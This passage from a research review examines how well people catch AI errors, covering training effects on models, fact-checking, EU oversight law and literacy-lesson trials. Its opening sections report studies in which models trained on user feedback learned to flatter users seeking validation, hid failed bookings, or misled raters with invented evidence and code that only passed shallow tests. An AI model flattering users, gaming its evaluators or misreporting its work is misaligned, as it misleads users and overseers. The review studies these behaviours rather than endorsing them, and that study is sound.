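Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the behaviour either. Using another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data had mixed results. In a booking experiment, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began discouraging users from booking at all.

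*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model can't easily tell what each user wants. Some of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. After training, the researchers showed the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, and used the forum's verdicts as the right answers.

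Before training, the model told 34% of posters who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. That figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation. It hardly changed when training included no such users.

The model also became more likely to side with people who weren't at fault. Its sensitivity (d′) didn't fall, so it could still tell the two groups apart equally well, but its response bias shifted towards taking anyone's side. Asking for honesty made little difference. Among at-fault posters, the increase was 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who didn't.

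When the researchers told the model each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It sided with users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became tougher on other users who were at fault. Susceptible users are likely to bear most of the harm if a model can identify them, but careful users also get worse answers if it can't. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may be better at telling users apart.

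Neither experiment involved real users. Zhang and colleagues also varied what users wanted, not how well they noticed errors. Someone may reward a flattering answer while knowing that it is wrong. The experiments show how uneven feedback can affect a model, but not how much it affects commercial chatbots.

### Can training make errors harder to catch?

Paid raters are harder to target individually because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. The model could still learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

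*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method of training a model on people's ratings. The researchers trained models using automated stand-ins for those ratings, then gave people three minutes to check each of the models' answers about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program.

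| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, raters' judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The automated ratings imitated a different kind of human judgement in each row. For programs, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. People approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers became hardly any more accurate. Some answers about the stories used invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed all the simple tests that people wrote.

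However, the training may have been unrealistic. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The system that produced the ratings didn't see the stories at all, so it could reward a model only for sounding right.

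Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and reran the story version based on general preferences with a newer model. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign that the model was gaming its ratings disappeared. They didn't repeat the other story version, the full programming experiment or the tests with people.

The original results still show that people accept more wrong answers when a model has learned to sound convincing without learning to be correct. But the results are weak evidence that ordinary training with paid raters has this effect. There is stronger reason to worry about training on user feedback. Even according to the critique, it has already created problems in real products. Carroll worked on both the critique and the experiment with susceptible users.

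### Can a few skilled people protect everyone?

Most people don't need to catch an error if someone else catches it and can get it fixed. Suppose only one person in 1,000 would notice and report a particular error. The chance of at least one report is 99.3% if 5,000 people see the error, but 1% if ten people do. A few skilled people can therefore protect a large audience from a false news story, but they can't do much about an answer that a chatbot gives to one person.

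Ordinary people can be good fact-checkers when their judgements are combined well. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen et al., 2021) compared 1,128 Americans with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. The crowd read only the headlines and opening sentences, while the professionals researched the articles. The average ratings of small, politically balanced crowds agreed with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals agreed with each other.

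People in the crowd who knew more about politics and did better on reasoning puzzles agreed more with the fact-checkers. Averaging the crowd's judgments still worked, probably because many mistakes went in opposite directions and cancelled out. Averaging would work less well for AI errors that mislead most people in the same direction. The study also didn't test chatbot answers.

Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a stricter rule. Users can propose a correction to a post, but the correction normally appears to everyone only if people who have tended to disagree with each other in the past agree that it is helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to get a misleading correction published. But as with the six-vote rule, an accurate correction can fail because too few people on one side recognise that it is right.

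Individual chatbot answers have no equivalent audience, but companies can look for patterns across many conversations. That is partly how OpenAI recognised its mistake in 2025. It monitored early use of the new model and began withdrawing it within days. User feedback helped reveal the problem, although the same kind of feedback had made the model look good before release.

Skilled checkers also need the power to act on what they notice. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems that testers notice, even when user tests look good, which moves its process closer to the one-report rule. This policy would probably have helped in April 2025, though the company would still have to decide which of its testers' concerns were serious.

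### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or education. Companies must design these systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. The article mentions automation bias, and another part of the Act requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

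The law relies on selected people rather than on whoever uses the system, so differences across the whole population matter less. But selection doesn't remove weaknesses that skilled people share. In the Greek marking experiment, teachers left much of the error in a wrong mark uncorrected even though they could see which answers were right.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so any one of them can stop a false match. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

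If two people each independently had a 30% chance of catching a false match, together they would catch 51% of false matches. If one had a 60% chance and the other had none, they would catch 60%. But if half of all false matches were too convincing for anyone to catch, and each person independently had a 60% chance of catching each of the others, together they would catch 42%. A second person helps most when they judge the match without seeing the first person's decision and don't rely on the same misleading AI explanation.

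## Does teaching people about AI help them catch its errors?

Lessons on the flaws in AI-made images help people recognise such images, at least for a while. The evidence that lessons help people notice a chatbot's wrong answers is much weaker, although some lessons have changed how people question a chatbot or how readily they comply with it. No trial has reliably shown that a lesson narrows the gap between people who catch many errors and people who catch few.

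### A short text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 pupils to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. Reading it took 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only the introduction, which took about a minute. All the pupils then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use that answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

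| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 37 of 76 (49%) | 38 of 68 (56%) |
| Right answers rejected | 28 of 76 (37%) | 13 of 68 (19%) |
| d′ | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |

Pupils accepted 52% of the wrong answers overall. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to show that the text doesn't work. By a rough calculation, the margin of error runs from a 27 percentage point fall in the share of wrong answers accepted to a 13 point rise.

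The rise in rejected right answers is statistically significant, but it is only 0.7 of a puzzle per pupil, and two of the four puzzles account for 31 of the 41 rejections. The researchers also compared the groups on several other outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. If the rise is real, the text may have made pupils more suspicious of every answer. Puppart and Aru doubt this because suspicious pupils should also have rejected more wrong answers, but the pupils who read the text did reject slightly more, and the sample is too small to rule out a larger increase. The difference in sensitivity (d′) is also too uncertain to show that the text made pupils worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

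Many pupils probably couldn't have checked ChatGPT's answers, however much they knew about it. They rejected 69 wrong answers and then chose from four other options, one of which was right. They picked the right one only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some of those rejections must have been hunches, because a pupil who had found ChatGPT's mistake could usually have solved the puzzle.

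Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did help. In one, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other, over-reliance fell after a text warned people that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data. That warning told people when to expect errors, which is more useful than knowing only that errors happen. But earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

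### Doctors with 20 hours of training

People can still miss AI errors even after a long course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to instruct them and how to judge their output. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the patients.

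| | Sound advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the reasoning score did not fall in the three cases with error-free advice, it fell by about 28 points in the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the advice may have been larger.

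The training may still have helped, because untrained doctors might have done even worse, but the trial didn't include any. It also had no doctors working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only doctors with AI training, and let some of them use GPT-4o. Those with GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for the others, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university where the lead researcher works. So trained doctors can gain a lot from an LLM's usual advice and still miss its errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested cues instead of more teaching, to see whether they help 72 AI-trained doctors.

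### A workshop on questioning a chatbot

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils heard how LLMs work and why they make mistakes, then practised with a chatbot in small groups. They predicted whether it would answer a given question satisfactorily, asked the question, judged the reply and improved the question.

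Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, as did pupils who hadn't attended the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was complete | 74% | 79% |
| Used the suggested question when it was incomplete | 52% | 67% |
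| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

When a follow-up question was needed, the workshop pupils asked one about twice as often as the other pupils. Workshop pupils who asked these follow-ups also wrote better final answers, by about 5 points out of 20, but the other pupils saw no such benefit from asking. The workshop may therefore have taught pupils to ask better follow-ups as well as more of them, though stronger pupils may simply have asked more.

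Pupils who attended also scored higher at recognising which suggested questions were incomplete, with a d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28 for the others, but this difference was less clear and could be due to chance.

The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so pupils weren't assigned at random, and the 76 in the workshop group may already have been better at science than the 40 others. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less keen on school, their absence would make the workshop group look better than it should. These problems could easily explain a difference of one point in final scores. They are less likely to explain the doubling of follow-ups, but pupils who had just attended a workshop on questioning a chatbot may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

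The chatbot's poor answers were mostly incomplete, and the workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources, so the study can't show whether the pupils would notice a false statement. Follow-up questions are still useful for finding out what an answer left out.

### Playing the part of an LLM

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute online lesson in which people act as an LLM in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between two replies to earn a reward. Some exercises show how LLMs persuade people, for example by appealing to their emotions.

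The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to take this lesson or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money by any means, and one recommended hotels, favouring some over others.

The lesson reduced the odds that people would go along with the chatbot by 42%. If half of an untrained group would go along, a reduction of this size would lower the share to about 37%. But the margin of error runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the true effect could be tiny.

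The lesson seems to have made people harder to persuade in general, since fewer of them gave to the charity or chose a favoured hotel. This looks more like a change in response bias than better judgement.

One result suggested better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot that would try anything ($43, compared with $61). But the lesson may have changed who agreed to pay, and the money was imaginary. The experiment also can't show whether the role-play itself helped, because the video was passive and taught people less about persuasion.

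### Five lessons about images

Lessons about AI-made images have had clearer results. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson among 1,200 Americans, who then judged ten fake images and five real ones. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 600 people, after registering their plan.

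The first lesson described common flaws, such as merged fingers, glossy skin and impossible shadows. The second added a picture of each flaw, and the third turned those pictures into a game in which people had to find the flaw within 30 seconds. In the fourth, people judged ten images and learned after each one whether they were right, but not why. The fifth explained how AI generates images. The table shows the results right after each lesson, with d′ calculated from the overall rates.

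| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | d′ | Fakes, repeat | Real images, repeat | d′, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 1.28 | 68% | 83% | 1.45 |
| Text | 69% | 83% | 1.44 | 80% | 78% | 1.59 |
| Text and pictures | 74% | 80% | 1.49 | 81% | 83% | 1.84 |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 1.30 | 78% | 75% | 1.43 |
| Feedback only | 60% | 84% | 1.26 | 69% | 85% | 1.54 |
| How AI makes images | 64% | 84% | 1.37 | 72% | 80% | 1.43 |

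The lesson with pictures helped most. It raised the share of fakes that people recognised by 13 percentage points in both experiments and produced the largest rise in d′. The text alone helped less. In the repeat, the game raised recognition of fakes by 9 points but lowered recognition of real images by almost as much, so people became more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart.

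Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons generally didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but most of their tests of this were inconclusive. In the first experiment, for example, recognition of real images was 4 points lower after the lesson with pictures than without a lesson, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 9 points.

Two weeks later, people who had taken the lesson with pictures still recognised more fakes than people without a lesson. Their lead had shrunk from 13 points to 5 in the first experiment, which was no longer statistically significant, and from 13 to 9 in the repeat, which was still significant.

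### Training intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier training that did make people more suspicious. In one study, the training raised accuracy on AI-made faces by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5, possibly because it showed people no real faces.

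In a 30-minute lesson designed by Kamali and colleagues, an expert showed 32 US intelligence analysts 50 AI-made images and seven real photographs, some with ordinary flaws such as those caused by compressing a file. The analysts judged one set of 40 images before the lesson and another set of 40 after it. Half of them saw the two sets in the opposite order.

Based on the researchers' figures, the lesson raised analysts' accuracy by about 5.5 points, with gains of about 8 points on AI-made images and 3 on real ones. This is the average of the gains in two groups, about 1 point in one and 10 in the other. The researchers instead report the difference between those gains, 9 points, and say it came mostly from analysts recognising more real images. But both groups took the lesson, so that difference comes from one set of images being harder than the other, and the average is a better estimate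 of the lesson's effect.

Even after this correction, the analysts seem to have become better at telling the two kinds of image apart. A separate analysis, which averages the two groups, found that d′ rose by 0.36, with only a small and uncertain shift towards calling images AI-made. No group judged both sets without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first 40 images. The researchers also didn't test whether the gain lasted.

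### Why do some lessons work better than others?

The length of the lesson doesn't explain these results. A few minutes of text and pictures helped people recognise fake images, while doctors with 20 hours of training still made more mistakes when the AI gave them wrong advice.

Feedback isn't enough either. Ten rounds of it did little to help participants in Geissler and colleagues' study, who never learned what they had missed. More practice might help, but Geissler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given feedback on 128 images of faces improved only to about chance. Shaw and Nave's participants did benefit from feedback, but they were also paid for right answers.

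A more convincing explanation is that the successful image lessons told people what to look for. Someone who knows that AI often merges fingers can check a picture for that flaw. A wrong answer to a maths puzzle usually has no such sign, so the reader has to solve the puzzle or look up the answer. Showing people the flaws also worked better than explaining how AI makes images, which suggests that knowing AI's typical errors helps more than general knowledge of the technology.

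Lessons about specific flaws can go out of date because the flaws change, as Guo and colleagues found with the malformed teeth in AI-made faces. People who keep looking for an old flaw may even become too confident in images that lack it.

Lessons about chatbots may work better if they teach people what to do with an answer, as the French workshop did. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot for medical students, which combines a lecture on AI's limitations with an exercise using a chatbot.

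Some lessons also look more effective than others because of what the researchers measured. If Geissler and colleagues had tested people only on fakes, the game would have looked like a success in the repeat study. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that pupils in 11 classrooms became better at writing instructions for a chatbot and more positive about using AI to learn. Neither result shows that the pupils would catch more AI errors, and greater confidence in AI could make them check less.

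People's own ratings are an especially poor measure of success. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their attitudes to AI and their ability to use it barely correlated with their final scores (0.01). Fan and colleagues' lesson raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted the chatbots. The Estonian pupils who read the full text felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but showed no clear improvement in judging its answers.

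### Do lessons narrow the gap between groups?

Kamali and colleagues compared analysts by their experience in digital forensics, which includes checking whether images are genuine, and by how often they used generative AI. The trial was small, and readers could easily mistake its results for an answer to whether teaching people about AI helps them catch its errors.

| Analysts | Accuracy before the lesson | Gain |
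|---|---|---|
| No forensic experience | 62.7% | 9.2 points |
| Less than a year | 74.5% | 5.4 points |
| More than a year | 73.9% | 2.0 points |
| Rarely use generative AI | 68.4% | 2.9 points |
| Sometimes use it | 73.0% | 6.0 points |
| Use it often or daily | 72.4% | 7.2 points |

The gap between analysts with no forensic experience and those with the most fell from about 11 points to 4. But the gap between rare and frequent users of AI grew from 4 points to about 8. Each group had only about ten people, so neither change is reliable.

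Geissler and colleagues found some signs in their larger sample that teaching narrowed the gaps by age and education. The text lesson helped people with less education more, and the game helped older people more. These results would be encouraging if they held up, given older people's difficulty with AI-made portraits.

There are good reasons to doubt these results, however. The researchers compared seven characteristics for each of the five lessons, and 6 of the 35 comparisons were statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance alone. All five lessons shared the same comparison group, so if that group was unusual, it could have produced several of the significant results.

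The estimated effects are also suspiciously large. Without a lesson, recognition of fakes fell by about 0.2 points per year of age. After the game, it rose by almost 0.4 points per year of age, which would mean that a short game had made older people clearly better than younger people at recognizing fakes. The analysis covered only fakes, so older people may have become more suspicious of every image.

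The other trials provide even less evidence about gaps between groups. The only personal detail Clerc and colleagues collected was pupils' year group, and Puppart and Aru's pupils were all 18 or 19. A proper test would need to be much larger. Geissler and colleagues calculated that they needed 155 people per lesson to detect a typical benefit. Detecting a difference in benefit half that size between two equal-sized groups would take about 2,500 people per lesson.

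Even in a large trial, a narrower gap in accuracy wouldn't prove that the weaker group learned more from the lesson. In the portrait study, people in their 20s got 88.5% of the images right and people in their 60s got 65.9%. Suppose a lesson raised d′, which measures how well people tell real portraits from fake ones, by 0.4 in both groups, and neither group leaned towards calling images real or fake. The older group's accuracy would rise by about 7 points and the younger group's by only 3, because the younger group has less room to improve. The gap would narrow from about 23 points to 19, even though d′ rose equally in both groups.

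## Do the gains from media literacy last, and do they reach those who need them?

Short lessons in media literacy usually produce small gains that are hard to detect a few weeks later. One longer course, taught over about four months in India, produced gains that lasted at least another four months and were similar for richer and poorer pupils. In other trials, people who probably needed the lessons most were less likely to follow the instructions or come back for the final test.

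Media literacy is the ability to find, analyse and judge what newspapers, websites and other media present. Researchers have tested media literacy lessons on far more people than lessons about AI. Most of the media literacy lessons cover news or health claims, regardless of who or what wrote them. The results therefore apply best to AI-made misinformation, which people in 27 European countries judged about as well as they judged human-made fakes. The results are a weaker guide to whether people would notice a chatbot's wrong answers.

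### How large are the gains?

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found an overall effect of d = 0.60. Lessons reduced belief in false claims (d = 0.27), improved discernment (d = 0.76) and reduced the sharing of misinformation (d = 1.04). The average person who took a lesson resisted false claims better than about 61% of people who didn't, and showed better discernment than about 78% of them.

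These numbers are hard to reconcile. Discernment improves only if people believe false claims less or true claims more. If belief in false claims fell by 0.27, belief in true claims would typically have to rise by 0.5 to 0.8 for discernment to improve by 0.76. Few lessons raise it that much, so the averages probably come from different sets of experiments.

Large trials have also found much smaller effects. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, cite gains in discernment of 0.11 in India and 0.12 to 0.15 in Côte d'Ivoire. They describe the 0.32 gain from their own course as substantially larger than earlier results, but it is less than half the meta-analysis average.

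Unpublished failures may explain part of the difference. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 80 experiments in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* and found that researchers had registered only 27.5% of them in advance. If a small unregistered trial finds no effect, it can easily go unpublished without other researchers knowing it took place.

The evidence that media literacy affects sharing is the least convincing. Experiments often measure what people say they would share rather than what they actually share. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) report null results from two preregistered field studies.

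In the meta-analysis, effects were larger for lessons with several sessions than for single sessions, and for college students than for adults recruited through websites for paid online work. These two patterns may overlap, because it is easier to get students to attend a series of classes.

### Better judgement or more doubt?

A lesson can increase discernment, the gap between the shares of true and false claims people believe, without making them better at telling the two apart. Suppose people believe 90% of true claims and 69% of false ones. After a lesson that makes them more suspicious, they believe 65% of true claims and 35% of false ones. Discernment has grown from 21 points to 30, but sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they distinguish true claims from false ones, is still about 0.8.

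*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* sets out Pfänder and Altay's plan to reanalyse the raw data from many experiments, to find out whether such interventions help people tell true from false or just make them more sceptical. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), they reported interim results from 13 experiments and concluded that the answer was "not (yet) clear".

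Two other reanalyses reached opposite conclusions about inoculation, which shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they will recognise it later. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* used data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training both made people more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious.

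The choice of test items may explain part of this conflict. Someone who has learned to recognise a manipulative trick should do well when the unreliable items use it and the reliable ones don't, but that knowledge helps less with plainly worded headlines. Bad News, one of the best-known inoculation games, fits this explanation. Players learn to recognise deceptive tactics and then rate tweets that use them as less reliable. But *Re-examining the bad news game* found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. It also describes an earlier reanalysis in which, with two exceptions, the game made people more suspicious but no better at telling true news from fake.

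Simchon and colleagues studied only inoculation, so the less favourable reanalysis is more relevant to ordinary media literacy lessons. Much of the gain in the 49-experiment meta-analysis may therefore come from participants becoming more doubtful.

Extra doubt can do harm because most news is true. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) cites an estimate that about 99% of the news people see is not known to be false. At that rate, a lesson that led people to reject an extra 10% of false stories and an extra 3% of true ones would make them reject one more false story and about 30 more true ones per 1,000. That could still be worthwhile if the false story were dangerous, such as a fake cure.

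### What remains after a few weeks?

Most studies don't test whether a gain lasts. Of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 measured the effects immediately after the intervention.

In *Strategies to combat misinformation*, Orosz, Faragó and colleagues (2024) tested a 15-minute online exercise on 1,476 Hungarian secondary-school pupils. Half read six tips for spotting false news and wrote a letter explaining them to an older relative. The other half wrote a letter about how to avoid embarrassing behaviour on social media. Immediately afterwards, the first group was better at recognising fake headlines as inaccurate (d = 0.17). Four weeks later, the difference was only d = 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

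The gain may not have vanished completely, and it may not have faded at all. Only 832 pupils took the later test, and by a rough calculation the margin of error runs from −0.1 to 0.2. In an earlier trial of the same exercise with young adults, the effect fell only from 0.32 to 0.22 over four weeks.

The pupils who left the Hungarian trial had lower scores on reasoning puzzles than those who stayed, and were more likely to be boys, older or from an ethnic minority. About a third of the minority pupils took the later test, compared with more than half of the others. Some pupils were absent because of a COVID wave and others entered the wrong identification code, so lack of interest doesn't explain all the losses.

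Pupils who followed the instructions properly tended to have better-educated parents and higher reasoning scores. Within this group, those who particularly enjoyed effortful thinking still showed a clear benefit after four weeks. The exercise may therefore have lasting effects mainly on pupils who already have these advantages. But across all pupils, the researchers found no reliable difference in benefit by family background, reasoning or enjoyment of thinking.

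Adults in Germany also showed no clear advantage after a short delay. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, published in July 2026, reports a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 people. One group learned lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to see what other sources say about it, and another learned to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both lessons improved discernment slightly, though some of the improvements could have been due to chance.

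Two weeks later, discernment had improved in all the groups, and the researchers could no longer distinguish the trained groups from the untrained one. Everyone may have improved because they had practised on the first test or because the later items were easier.

The lessons also seem to have led both groups to search for information more. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, and searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones, which is better than general suspicion. The habit of searching should also be useful with a chatbot, because a user can look up its claims elsewhere.

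Supporters of populist radical-right parties had the lowest discernment before the German lessons. Participants improved slightly on average, but neither that average nor the starting scores can show whether these supporters improved more than others or caught up.

### Four months of classes in Bihar

The best evidence that gains can last comes from Bihar, India's poorest state. Amar and colleagues worked with a state government agency to teach pupils aged 13 to 18 about health misinformation. They enrolled 13,592 pupils in 583 villages and randomly chose which villages got the course. The course had four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Pupils in the other villages took classes in conversational English, so both groups spent time with a teacher and their peers.

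The table compares the Bihar results with those of the Hungarian exercise. The Bihar figures measure discernment, while the Hungarian ones measure only how well people recognised fake headlines.

| Programme | Effect soon afterwards | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letter exercise, young adults | 0.32 | 0.22 after four weeks |
| Letter exercise, secondary-school pupils | 0.17 | 0.05 after four weeks |
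| Classes in Bihar | 0.32 | 0.26 after four months |

The Bihar pupils also became better at judging political news (0.31), which the classes had deliberately avoided. The political stories had spread during India's 2024 election, after the course ended, so pupils couldn't have remembered the answers from class. Their parents became better at judging health claims (0.27), perhaps because pupils discussed their homework and brought summaries home.

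Some of the initial gain may have come from pupils doubting all claims more. Before the course, pupils believed almost everything, and in the first survey those who had taken it were slightly less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones. Four months later, they were still less likely to believe false claims, but there was no clear difference for true ones. The later results look more like better judgement than suspicion alone, which should have kept belief in true claims lower too. However, many of the true claims about health were very easy, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.

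The benefits didn't depend consistently on pupils' income, caste, religion, age or knowledge of science, so the course didn't clearly narrow or widen existing gaps. Girls and boys improved equally at telling true from false, but only boys became more willing to act against misinformation, for example by volunteering to correct rumours in their community. Amar and colleagues attribute this to social norms that make it harder for girls to speak up in public.

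Dropout was also much lower than in Hungary. The researchers reached 88% of pupils for the first survey, and dropout was similar in both groups. Pupils attended three of the four classes on average, and the results include those who missed some or all of them. However, the researchers enrolled only pupils whose families had expressed interest in a government course, so the trial can't show how the classes would affect children whose families had no interest.

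The course's length may not be the only reason it worked. Amar and colleagues hired 50 teachers from 400 applicants, including journalists and fact-checkers, and the state offered pupils a certificate. The researchers recruited the English teachers separately, so better teaching could explain some of the difference between the groups.

Repeated classes still seem to matter, because earlier one-off lessons mostly failed in similar places. In one study that Amar and colleagues cite, a list of tips helped urban, English-speaking Indians who used the internet, but the same approach had no effect when researchers taught it face to face to people offline. Such a lesson could widen the gap between people who are online and those who are not.

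### Do older adults benefit?

Moore and Hancock evaluated MediaWise for Seniors, a one-hour online course that taught older Americans lateral reading and how to find earlier copies of an image. The 143 people who completed the course and both surveys had an average age of 67. The comparison group was 238 people from Lucid, a paid research website. The table shows how often each group judged headlines correctly.

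| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Course, true headlines | 52% | 88% |
| Course, false headlines | 75% | 82% |
| Course, all headlines | 64% | 85% |
| Comparison group, all headlines | 55% | 57% |

The course group's d′ rose from about 0.7 to 2.1. Participants also became much more willing to believe true headlines, so the course didn't simply make them suspicious. They were more likely to look up headlines before answering, which probably explains much of the gain. The fact-checking site Snopes had examined all the stories behind the headlines, so people could often find the answer with a quick search.

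The true benefit is probably smaller. People chose to take the course, and before it began they scored 9 points higher than the comparison group. The comparison group may also have been unusually poor at the task, as Lucid's participants were in Sultan and colleagues' analysis. People who spend an hour learning about misinformation may try harder on the second test than people answering another paid survey.

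The results can't show whether the weakest participants gained most, and they cover only people who finished, which leaves out anyone who found the course too difficult. A similar course in Spain lost a substantial share of its older participants. *Psychological Interventions for Mis/Disinformation Detection* (Barnett, Warmelink and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who attended at least five sessions became better at recognising true headlines but improved less on false ones. They also became more confident than their results justified.

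Barnett and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of people aged 50 and over. Fifteen found some benefit, but the review counted any improvement in detection, thinking or behaviour as a benefit. In six of the ten studies that compared age groups, older people did worse on the tests or improved less than younger people. For example, older players gained less from the game Bad News, which its designers had aimed at people aged 15 to 35. The review found little evidence on people over 70, and online recruitment excludes many people with the weakest digital skills.

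Courses about headlines may also miss older people's main weakness, recognising AI-made pictures. Searching for earlier copies of an image can expose an old photograph with a false caption, but a newly generated face may have no earlier copy.

### Who chooses to learn?

Few trials can show whether lessons reach people with little education. Droog and colleagues found that 45% of the experiments they reviewed didn't report participants' education. About two-thirds drew participants from North America or Europe, and only 7.5% from Africa.

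In the reanalysis of 30 experiments, people who were older, male, more educated or more analytical tended to be better at telling true from false information after lessons. They may have been better at it before the lessons too, so the result doesn't prove that they learned more. If more educated people do gain more, lessons could widen the gap between education levels.

Even a lesson that helps everyone equally will widen gaps if mainly skilled people sign up. *Self-Selection into Digital Literacy Interventions Against Misinformation* (Stock, Hertwig and Kozyreva, 2026) describes an experiment with 7,000 people in Germany and the United States that assigns some people to lessons at random and lets others choose, so researchers can compare the people who would benefit with those who would volunteer.

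### What are governments doing?

Media literacy lessons in compulsory schooling reach many people who wouldn't volunteer for a course. Amar and colleagues list Finland, Estonia, New Jersey and California among the places that have introduced or promoted media literacy in schools. Finland had the highest score in Truth Quest, but that doesn't show that its lessons caused the result.

The clearest measured result from a programme run with a government comes from Bihar. Amar and colleagues estimate that the course moved the average pupil from the 50th to the 61st percentile and cost $4.84 per pupil. They calculate that it could cost less than $1 with existing public-school teachers and without start-up expenses, but the trial didn't test that version. The researchers avoided using those teachers because many were overburdened or often absent.

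Governments are also starting to treat AI as part of media literacy. In Australia, the National Science and Technology Council's *Information resilience* (2026) calls AI literacy critical to coping with misinformation.

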